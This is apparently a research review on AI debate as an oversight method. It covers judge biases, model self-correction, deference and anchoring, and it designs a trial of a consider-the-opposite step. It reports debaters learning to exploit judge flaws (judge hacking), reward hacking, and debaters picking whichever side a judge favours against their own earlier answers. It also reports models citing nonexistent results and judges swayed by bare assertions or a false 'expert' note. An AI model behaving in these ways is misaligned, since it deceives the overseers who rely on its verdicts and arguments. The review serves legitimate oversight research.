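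Model judges seem to favor whoever speaks second. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In sequential debates, where the second debater could read the first's argument before replying, the second had a significant advantage. The second debater had one more chance to attack, and the first could not answer the final turn. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate makes judges more accurate.

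In the four unmanipulated debates from Liu and colleagues' study, human judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while six language models that read the same texts chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. The difficulty of the stories cannot by itself explain why people and models leaned in opposite directions. But 15 of 24 is well within what chance would produce, and people may have found different evidence convincing than the models did.

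Experimenters can avoid much of the effect of speaking order by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the judge each debate in both orders. The human debates in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues used this design, so speaking order is unlikely to explain their results.

In the 2025 experiment, debaters that could choose a side tended to choose the one that a description of the judge suggested the judge would favor, even when it contradicted their own earlier answers. If the judge leans toward the wrong answer, both debaters might choose to defend it, leaving the judge with no opposing argument. Assigning opposite sides prevents this, but it may require a debater to argue against its own earlier answer, and models were less persuasive when they did that. Mill's preference for opponents who believe what they say may therefore apply to AI debaters too, at least in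 front of a model judge.

### Errors that debaters could learn to exploit

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained against the judge. Training matters because a debater rewarded for winning will repeat whatever wins, including arguments that succeed because of a flaw in the judge. Researchers call this judge hacking. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win. Random errors are less dangerous because they favor the false side no more often than the true one and give a debater no consistent flaw to learn to exploit.

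Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries could reduce the risk if the jurors do not have the same biases. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments with panels of identical models illustrate why this condition matters. When most panel members had the same false belief, a majority vote preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three to seven members did not help.

Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker model as judge. The proposed answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on another AI model's ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing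 the task properly.

Kenton and colleagues' instructions to the judge also limit what a debater can gain from an unsupported claim. One version, for a judge who hears only the model defending its own answer, tells the judge to ignore persuasive language and to mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. The instructions warn that the model might cite results that do not exist. A judge who follows this rule does not have to decide whether an unfamiliar theorem is real, but will sometimes reject a correct answer because the solution leaves out a proof.

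## Language models correcting themselves and being corrected

Many AI debates use a language model as judge. Such a judge could also correct itself if prompting it to look for its own errors worked as well as an outside objection, but early results were discouraging. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction from prompts alone, except on tasks unusually suited to it. More recent experiments help explain these failures.

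### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o the title question after it had answered a different one. The idea comes from research on debiasing people, including Koriat and colleagues' experiments. A model's training data contain many counterarguments that the model will not mention unless asked.

Hills tried the prompt on three flawed answers. In the first, the model had to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words, and it gave Sara the family words and John the work words. After the prompt, it attributed this to gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. The second was an answer to a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist. The model chose a diagnosis-like answer although "I don't know" was available, but after the prompt it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.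 In the third, the model described the "too much choice" effect, in which people with many options choose less often or less happily, but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that had found an average effect of almost zero. After the prompt, it mentioned failed replications and publication bias.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, and got similar ones from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Models can evidently produce objections that they left out at first. But Hills used no control condition and did not measure accuracy. "Yes, I could be wrong" is a reasonable reply to almost any question, and Hills did not try the prompt on sound answers, where it might have created needless doubt. The 2026 journal version, listed in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), has a more modest title, which refers to helping models "identify their own biases"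 rather than to debiasing them.

### Reviewing one's own answers

An experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) measured what happens to correct answers under review. One model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model then revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own work, it flagged a larger share of the errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from another model family flagged fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Its rejections led to a repaired answer 43% of the time, compared with 15% for self-review.

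Self-review did little damage only because the model mostly kept its answers anyway. Of the 18 correct answers that self-review rejected, the model kept 15 and changed 3 to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18, its accuracy would have been lower than with no review. A model that looks for faults in its own answers seems to report them whether or not they exist, so its objections are weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

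Outside reviewers may do better partly because they are more capable models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Reviewing in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, was not significantly better than reviewing in the same session (28.6% versus 27.1% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real). One fresh review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so Song could not separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one.

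### The same error with a different author

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) held the error constant and changed only its apparent author. Models saw a question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the user's error but not the identical error in its own reply has the knowledge to fix it but fails to use it. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as one minus the ratio of accuracy after the model's own error to accuracy after the user's error. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without training in extended reasoning was 64.5%.

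The blind spot seems to come from training. Most of the ordinary training examples that Tsui examined contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contained dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

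These figures overstate how much a change of author would help a real judge, because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui presented models' real mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest were probably beyond the models' knowledge, and correcting those would take an opponent with new facts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because their errors are harder to correct. Tsui also acknowledges that the design changed more than authorship, because the model was continuing its own reply in one condition and answering a new message in the other.

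Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, compared a change of author with prompts that tell a model to distrust itself. They planted a wrong intermediate result in a model's reasoning, kept the tasks on which the model let it pass, and then counted how often the model explicitly named and rejected the result. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5-72B on 30 arithmetic problems.

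| What the model saw | Share of responses that rejected the wrong result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to audit its reasoning | 16.7% |
| A warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors | 3.3% |
| A warning that its arithmetic might be wrong | 0.0% |
| An instruction to restate its intermediate results and check them | 23.3% |
| The audit instruction, with the wrong result repeated as a stored memory | 70.0% |

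Presenting the claim as external significantly raised the rejection rate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and subjects, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the wrong result inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain did not come just from pointing to the error.

The final answers changed much less. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so scoring only their answers gave differences of up to 17 points in either direction, none of them significant. A judge that only has to choose between two answers may therefore gain little from being able to name its mistake, though with 30 tasks per setting, the tests could have missed a useful effect.

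Another test by Chen and colleagues is more worrying for consider-the-opposite. They planted false claims in problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from outside. Loman and colleagues' point that people correct less for information from their own heads seems to apply here too. A judge might accept its own specious objection without checking it as it would check an opponent's.

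### Stubbornness and deference

A model can both stick too firmly to its first answer and abandon it too readily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told each model what another model had answered and how often that other model was right, and let it choose again. The other model was fictional and gave no reasons. In half of the trials, the researchers hid the first model's earlier answer from it.

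Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted its answer, it changed 39.2% and 85.0% of the time, respectively. Seeing its answer raised its confidence by about 21 points even when the advice was blank. This attachment to its answer disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model.

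When its answer was hidden, Gemma reduced its confidence after opposing advice by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule justifies, but it responded nearly correctly to supporting advice. A judge who is 70% confident and hears the opposite from a source that is right 70% of the time should drop to 50%. A fall 2.6 times as large would take the judge to 18%. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

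These two faults partly offset each other. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence averaged 30 points below the Bayesian ideal when its answer was hidden, but only 9 points above it when the answer was visible. Correcting the stubbornness alone would have left its confidence further from the ideal.

Models do not always overweight contradiction. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions that hold by default but allow exceptions, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The difference may arise because Kumaran and colleagues gave models another model's opinion rather than evidence to reason about.

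How an objection is presented also matters. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions that another model had answered differently. Each model saw the other's answer either as a user's reply in the same conversation or side by side with its own answer, for it to judge. The first two columns of figures are averages over the eight models. The last column applies these averages to a judge that starts out right 70% of the time.

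| Form of the objection | Changed a wrong answer to the right one | Gave up a right answer | Accuracy of a judge that began at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers with their reasoning, side by side | 56% | 31% | 65% |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 58% |
| User's reply with only the other answer | 32% | 16% | 68% |
| "Are you sure?" and the other answer | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Flat statement of what the answer should be | 93% | 76% | 45% |

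The models were always more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, so they were selective. But an assertion without reasons made them give way most often and least selectively. It would raise accuracy only for a judge that started out right less than 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the side-by-side comparison. The last column is only illustrative, because Kim and Khashabi used questions on which models disagreed, and the objection was always correct when the first answer was wrong. The differences in selectivity make rates of giving way hard to interpret on their own. SycoBench-600, a test that *FIGS* (2026) describes, reports both measures.

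Newer reasoning models may be less deferential. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), o3-mini held its position in debates for an average of 4.97 out of 5 turns. But a judge that can check the evidence can still be misled. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model grading a database migration confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, then failed the work because of a false note from an "expert". It gave the same work 0.99 without the note.

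### What each failure does to a verdict

If a judge is shown its provisional verdict again at the end of a debate and mostly repeats it, it will be about as accurate as it was at the start, however good the arguments are. This would make debate look useless, and a debater would win by defending whichever answer the judge already favored.

A deferential judge's verdict depends on who objects last, which may partly explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates. Training debaters with such a judge would reward confident assertion, since it sways the judge more than reasons do.

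Showing the judge each debate in both orders would often expose deference, because the two verdicts would contradict each other, but it would not expose stubbornness, because a stubborn judge gives the same verdict both times. Agreement between the two orders is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

How the arguments are presented to the judge also matters. A transcript with both advocates' arguments resembles Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison, where their models made the largest net improvement. A judge that answers first and then receives each objection as a new message is closer to their conversational format, where most of the models switched away from right answers more often.

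### Prompts against anchoring and deference

Consider-the-opposite reduced anchoring among the car experts, but instructions have been less effective with models. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tried step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to ignore the misleading hint. Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that anchoring in the stronger GPT models persisted despite both. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced the bias most, but no remedy eliminated it.

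Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, a method related to averaging a person's first and second guesses. In 45 preregistered tests on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about, and it was an increase in error.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that anchoring is a practical problem for judges because an earlier score can remain in the text a model reads when it judges again. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which a warning did not reduce this anchoring, though it improved accuracy in one experiment. Its own judges checked documents using an incomplete record. Warning them about the gaps helped most of them catch errors they had missed, but their false alarms also returned. The warning seems to have made them rely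 on the documents instead of the record, without making them better at weighing the two.

The closest test of consider-the-opposite on models is *SWAY* (2026), which measured deference as how far a model's answer shifts with what the user presupposes. A prompt told models to work out their answer under the user's assumption and under the opposite assumption before giving a final one. This brought the shift close to zero in most cases, and the models still responded to factual evidence. A simpler instruction had made Llama more deferential, but the two-sided prompt cut its score to 0.07 or less when the user's commitment was medium or high. However, Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against the user, and Gemma became more deferential in one setting. The score measures how much the user's wording affects the answer, so a model could reach zero and still be wrong.

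### How far the parallel with people goes

Models and people both scrutinize an argument less when it appears to be their own. Chen and colleagues tested models by changing an argument's label, and Trouche and colleagues played a similar trick on people. The words stayed the same in both experiments. Models and people are also limited to the facts they already have.

The explanations for this behavior in people are harder to apply to models. People may defend an answer to protect their reputation or their freedom to decide, and a model has neither. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) therefore defines confirmation bias in models by their behavior, as a tendency to amplify the assumptions in a prompt. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cautions that similar behavior is not evidence of similar processes. Tsui's results suggest that a shortage of corrections in the training data is a cause, one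 with no close human equivalent. A few thousand examples removed most of the effect.

Models and people differ most in how much they defer to others. In the life-expectancy experiments, people stayed close to their own estimates even when a stranger's was correct. A contradiction without reasons was usually enough to make Gemma abandon a hidden answer. Distrust of the source may therefore be the main obstacle to an opponent correcting a person, while a model judge may trust the opponent too much.

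Experimenters can also delete a model's first answer or tell it that another model wrote that answer, both of which are difficult to do with people. Trouche and colleagues had to deceive people into thinking their own answers were someone else's, and many noticed.

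## Adding a consider-the-opposite step to a two-sided AI debate

A judge who has read a two-sided debate has already seen an opponent attack whichever answer they favor. An instruction to consider the opposite could still help if the judge thinks of an objection that neither debater raised, gives more weight to the debaters' objections, or sees through a skillful case for the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have tested for these benefits after an AI debate, so the evidence comes from tasks that only partly resemble it.

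### What a judge's own objections could add

When the debaters know more than the judge, new objections are the least likely benefit of this step. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments did no better than guessing before they saw any arguments, so few of them can have known something the debaters had missed. A judge is more likely to find a new objection after a short debate (each of these debaters had three turns of at most 100 words), or when the answer depends on the judge's own circumstances, as in the forgotten passport example. The judge may also think of points that both debaters left out because they would hurt both debaters' cases. *Have you considered the opposite?* tested 100 police officers with and without the instruction and found a promising effect on the alternative hypotheses they formulated. But investigators, unlike debate judges, have no opponent to supply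 the alternative.

The step is more likely to change how judges treat objections they have already heard. Hirt and Markman's second study suggests that it might weaken judges' belief in right verdicts as well as wrong ones. Participants read about two teams and explained why one of them might win a game, which biased both their forecasts and the facts they remembered towards that team. Some then explained how the same team might win by a different margin. They still remembered mostly facts in that team's favor, but their forecasts were no more biased than those of a control group. The second explanation seems to have weakened people's belief in the outcome without giving them a more balanced view of the evidence.

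Hirt and Markman's third study suggests how the step could change wrong judgments more than right ones. Participants explained why the Montreal Expos would win their baseball division in 1993, and some then explained a win by another team. Hirt and Markman expected the second explanation to reduce belief in the Expos if the other team was a reasonable contender, but not if it was the Florida Marlins, who were in their first season. Plausibility did matter. The step should therefore sway judges who are right less than judges who are wrong, since a false answer should be harder to explain. But a debater defending a false answer tries to make it plausible, so a more skilled debater would weaken this protection.

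A judge must recognize rhetoric to guard against it. In Liu and colleagues' study, only 11% of judges identified the technique behind the manipulated arguments. Spotting the manipulated side did not make judges more accurate, because the researchers had manipulated the truthful side as often as the false one. Distrusting rhetoric would help only if false sides used more of it, which could happen if debaters learned to win by any means. If only the false side used manipulated arguments, and these had the 8.6-point effect that Liu and colleagues measured, a consider-the-opposite step that halved the effect would recover about four points of accuracy.

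### When the step raises accuracy

Suppose a share *a* of judges have the right answer after the debate, and the consider-the-opposite step corrects a share *w* of the wrong verdicts and overturns a share *r* of the right ones. The step then changes accuracy by *w*(1 − *a*) − *ra*, which is the earlier accuracy formula applied to a second stage.

Suppose the consider-the-opposite step corrects 15% of the judges who are wrong after the debate (*w*) and misleads 8% of those who are right (*r*). If 58% of judges are right after the debate, the step corrects 6.3 judges in every hundred and misleads 4.6, so accuracy rises by 1.7 points. If 80% are right, it corrects 3.0 and misleads 6.4, so accuracy falls by 3.4 points. The step doesn't change accuracy when the share of judges who are right after the debate is *w*/(*w* + *r*), here 65%.

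The step is worthwhile only if the rate at which it corrects wrong verdicts (*w*), divided by the rate at which it overturns right ones (*r*), is greater than the odds that a verdict was right to begin with. The more accurate the debate already is, the higher this ratio must be. At 58% accuracy, *w* must be more than about 1.4 times *r*, at 80% more than four times, and at 90% more than nine times.

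The 15% and 8% are invented, but they are close to the rates at which Carro and colleagues' judges switched answers after discussing a debate they had just read. Among judges who talked with other people, 6 of the 47 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 7 of the 80 who had been right switched to the wrong one. Among those who talked with two AI models, 9 of 48 switched to the right answer and 6 of 57 switched to the wrong one.

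| Step after the debate | Wrong verdicts corrected (*w*) | Right verdicts overturned (*r*) | Break-even accuracy | Change at 58% | Change at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 15% | 8% | 65% | +1.7 points | −3.4 points |
| Discussion with people | 13% | 9% | 59% | +0.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Discussion with two AI models | 19% | 11% | 64% | +1.8 points | −4.7 points |
| Invented, more selective | 15% | 3% | 83% | +4.6 points | +0.6 points |

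The counts are small, and discussion is different from looking for one's own errors. The COVID-19 judges whose consultant agreed with them switched at similar rates (19% and 10%). The similarity across such different settings may partly reflect how often people change an uncertain answer when asked again.

The step could be given only to judges who are unsure. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of verdicts were right after a debate, but 75.0% were right among the 27.6% of judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, so the other judges must have been right about 56% of the time. If *w* is 15% and *r* is 8% for everyone, giving the step to all the judges would raise accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and giving it only to the less confident ones would raise it by 1.5.

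Exempting confident judges from the step leaves their errors uncorrected, and it works only if confidence is a sign of accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' debates, it would have exempted the most confident judges, who were right less than half the time.

### Reflection prompts and checklists

Many prompts are meant to make people think harder, but some have no effect. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) compared five of them in a preregistered experiment with 1,748 people. The test was four trick questions, including one that asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people carelessly answer "first".

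| Prompt | Effect on the score, compared with a neutral writing task | Average length of the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral writing task | – | 368 seconds |
| Think for at least 20 seconds per question | None detectable | 380 seconds |
| Describe a time when careful reasoning paid off | None detectable | 493 seconds |
| Justify each answer in writing | 0.40 standard deviations | 559 seconds |
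| Short training on three common biases | 0.45 standard deviations | 553 seconds |
| Training and justification | 0.47 standard deviations | 697 seconds |

Telling people to take their time, or reminding them that reasoning is useful, made no detectable difference. Showing them how to reflect helped, but combining the two methods that worked had no clear added benefit. A consider-the-opposite step may therefore help less when added to a debate than it does on its own.

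Isler and colleagues point out that these questions mainly reward careful reading, and the training may have helped partly because its examples were so similar to the test. People can spot their mistake about the race by rereading the question, but a judge can't find out whether Concorde existed by rereading. The results are therefore most relevant when the transcript contains the decisive point and the judge has missed it.

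Asking for reasons does not always help. *Debiasing in a Minute or Less, or Too Good to Be True?* (2019) tested a prompt with only two questions, "How certain am I?" and "Why?", and found it ineffective in three experiments. Isler and colleagues also cite evidence that justifying decisions can make them worse when people want to reach a particular conclusion. A judge who leans strongly toward one side may have the same motivation.

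Courts have a similar problem. In 2007 the legal scholars Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich documented how far trial judges rely on intuition and discussed ways to make them deliberate, including more time, written opinions, training with feedback, and checklists. Isler and colleagues tested rough equivalents of the first three, and only the extra time failed. Liu and colleagues say that checklists have made different judges' decisions vary less. But judges who agree more are not necessarily right more often, and if a checklist led them all to make the same mistake, a majority vote could not correct it.

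Liu and colleagues propose something similar for AI debate. Before deciding, judges would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether each side's logic is valid, and how each side responded to counterarguments. They say the idea still needs testing.

The three items probably differ in value. Few of Liu and colleagues' participants could name the technique they had just read, which suggests that many judges lack the skill to assess logic. Assessing evidence is useful only if the judge knows which evidence matters, and which evidence mattered varied from case to case in their detective stories.

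Checking whether debaters respond to counterarguments looks the most promising, because even a judge with no expertise can see that a debater ignored an objection. But this could be unfair to whoever speaks first, because they can't answer the last turn. Judges could count only objections that a debater had a chance to answer.

A checklist also doesn't make judges consider the opposite. It applies to both sides equally, so judges can complete it by giving their favored side the higher mark on every line. In the 1984 capital-punishment experiment, telling participants to imagine the opposite result had an effect, but telling them to be fair did not. A checklist might work better if judges had to apply it first to the answer they were about to choose.

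### Before the debate, before the verdict, or both

A judge who considers the opposite before the debate cannot draw on the debaters' facts, so the step would mainly make the judge more open to them. Hirt and Markman mention a 1982 experiment by Anderson in which explaining both possible outcomes before seeing any information also reduced people's bias.

Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more accuracy from it, although the difference was not significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 points across their three debate groups. If an early consider-the-opposite step made judges a fifth more responsive to debate, whether it moved them toward or away from the right answer, the gain would be about 12 points. Where debate lowered accuracy overall, the loss would also grow.

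An early step also lets the debaters see what the judge wrote. They could then rebut a plausible but wrong objection before the verdict, whereas an objection the judge thinks of at the end goes unanswered. This matters because people and models both seem to check their own arguments less than those of others. However, a dishonest debater also learns which mistaken idea to encourage.

Just before the verdict, the judge has heard everything and can look for weaknesses in a particular answer. The judge should still be able to see the transcript, since people who think of new arguments can forget the ones they were given. Judges should also write before they commit to a verdict. In Isler and colleagues' experiment, participants submitted each answer together with its justification, so they could change the answer as they wrote. When Trouche and colleagues' participants answered first and justified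 afterward, few changed their minds.

Telling judges to argue against the answer they favor works only if they favor one, and asking them to state it may make them attached to it. Asking all judges for reasons against both answers avoids these problems but seems to be less effective. It improved calibration only slightly in one of Koriat and colleagues' experiments and had little effect on Zenker and colleagues' Swedish judges. As a compromise, judges could privately choose an answer, write reasons against it, and only then record a verdict.

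No direct evidence supports using the step at both points. Using it twice would double the time the judge spends writing, and the results of Isler and colleagues' combined condition give no reason to expect double the benefit.

### What to ask the judge for

When there are only two answers, the opposite of the judge's lean is the other answer, which one debater has just defended. Asking the judge to argue for it may produce a summary of that debater's case. Hirt and Markman found that considering any plausible alternative reduced bias, so the instruction can be broader: "Name a way in which the answer you are about to give could be wrong." The judge can then raise objections that the other debater would not make, such as that both answers rest on the same mistake. The judge also does not have to imagine being an opponent. Imagining this seems to make people less open to the arguments they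 write.

Asking for one or two reasons is safer than asking for many. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In the second experiment, students who did not know who had won put the chance of victory for the side they were asked about at 48% on average. Those who knew the winner said they would have given that side 58%. Listing two ways the other side might have won reduced this to 54%, and trying to list ten raised it to 68%. The improvement from listing two was not significant in a sample of 79, so the experiment is stronger evidence that listing ten reasons does harm than that listing two helps.

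The wording of the step can change what judges infer when they struggle to find objections. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that listing twelve alternatives also made hindsight bias worse, except when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, where there was a trend in the opposite direction. The step could therefore tell judges that people often struggle to find objections on unfamiliar subjects. This reassurance makes most sense for judges who know very little, because for those who know the subject, difficulty is a useful sign that they may be right. Asking for "up to two" reasons avoids most of the problem.

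Rating the other side's strength is quicker than writing arguments. It brought predictions closer together among Brenner and colleagues' readers, but they had seen only one side. After a debate, the judge has already formed an opinion of both sides, and a rating may only restate it. Writing at least requires the judge to produce a specific objection. Koriat and colleagues' first experiment doesn't show which method works better, because participants both wrote reasons and rated the strength of each one.

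Writing a justification added about 43 seconds per question in Isler and colleagues' experiment. Some people also skip the writing when they can. Only 242 of Liu and colleagues' 369 judges gave an explanation when it was optional.

### The missing trial

A trial of this step would compare the four conditions introduced at the start: no counterarguments, counterarguments written by the judge, a debate, and a debate followed by counterarguments written by the judge. All judges would choose between the same pairs of answers and record an initial choice and their confidence in it. Judges not assigned to write counterarguments would do a neutral writing task of similar length. The outcome would be the share of correct verdicts on questions whose answers experts had checked, with *w* and *r* reported separately.

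Yoking would show whether it matters that judges think of the objections themselves. Each judge in the combined condition would be paired with a partner who made the same initial choice and read the same debate, but who read the first judge's objections instead of writing any. Half of the partners would get the objections from another judge, and half would get them word for word from the opposing debater. If partners improved as much as writers, a debate could get the same benefit by supplying more objections. If partners improved less when the objections came from the debater than when they came from another judge, the difference would measure how much judges discount a source with a stake in the outcome.

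To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 58% to 63% at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 1,500 judges per condition. Carro and colleagues had between 80 and 127. Two groups of 127 could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. A five-point gain is itself optimistic, because if *r* is 8%, the step would have to correct 23% of wrong verdicts to produce it. Detecting the 1.7-point gain in the earlier example would take nearly 14,000 judges per condition.

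Recording a provisional verdict after the debate would let researchers compare each judge's verdict before and after the step, so the trial would need fewer judges. About 450 would be enough to detect a five-point gain, and about 3,100 to detect a gain of 1.7 points. Some judges change their answers whenever they are asked twice, so the trial would also need a control group that answers twice without the step. If that group switched as often as the group that took the step, detecting a five-point gain would take about 900 judges in each group. A provisional verdict might also make judges more stubborn, which researchers could check by asking only a random half of the judges for one.

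Paying 6,000 judges in the four main conditions would cost a manageable $27,000 to $30,000 at the rate Liu and colleagues used, which was $4.50 for a 15-minute session plus 50 cents for a right answer. That excludes recruitment fees and replacements for excluded participants. Liu and colleagues excluded 8% of their participants, and Carro and colleagues kept 507 of about 690.

Uneven dropout is a more serious problem than expense. In Isler and colleagues' experiment, 21% of the people who had to describe a past success of careful reasoning never finished, compared with at most 5% in the other conditions. Those who followed the instructions fully scored much higher than those who did not, probably in part because careful people follow instructions. If a consider-the-opposite step drove away careless judges, the remaining judges would look more accurate even if the step improved no one's judgment.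 The analysis should therefore keep every judge in their randomly assigned condition, whether or not they wrote anything useful, and the neutral task should be equally tedious.

The questions should also vary in difficulty. A trial that used only debates with 58% accuracy could find a real benefit and lead people to add the step to debates with 80% accuracy, where the same rates of correction and error would do harm. If accuracy ranged from about 50% to 90% across the questions, researchers could see whether *w* and *r* stay constant as debates improve, or whether judges who have heard a good debate are harder to mislead.
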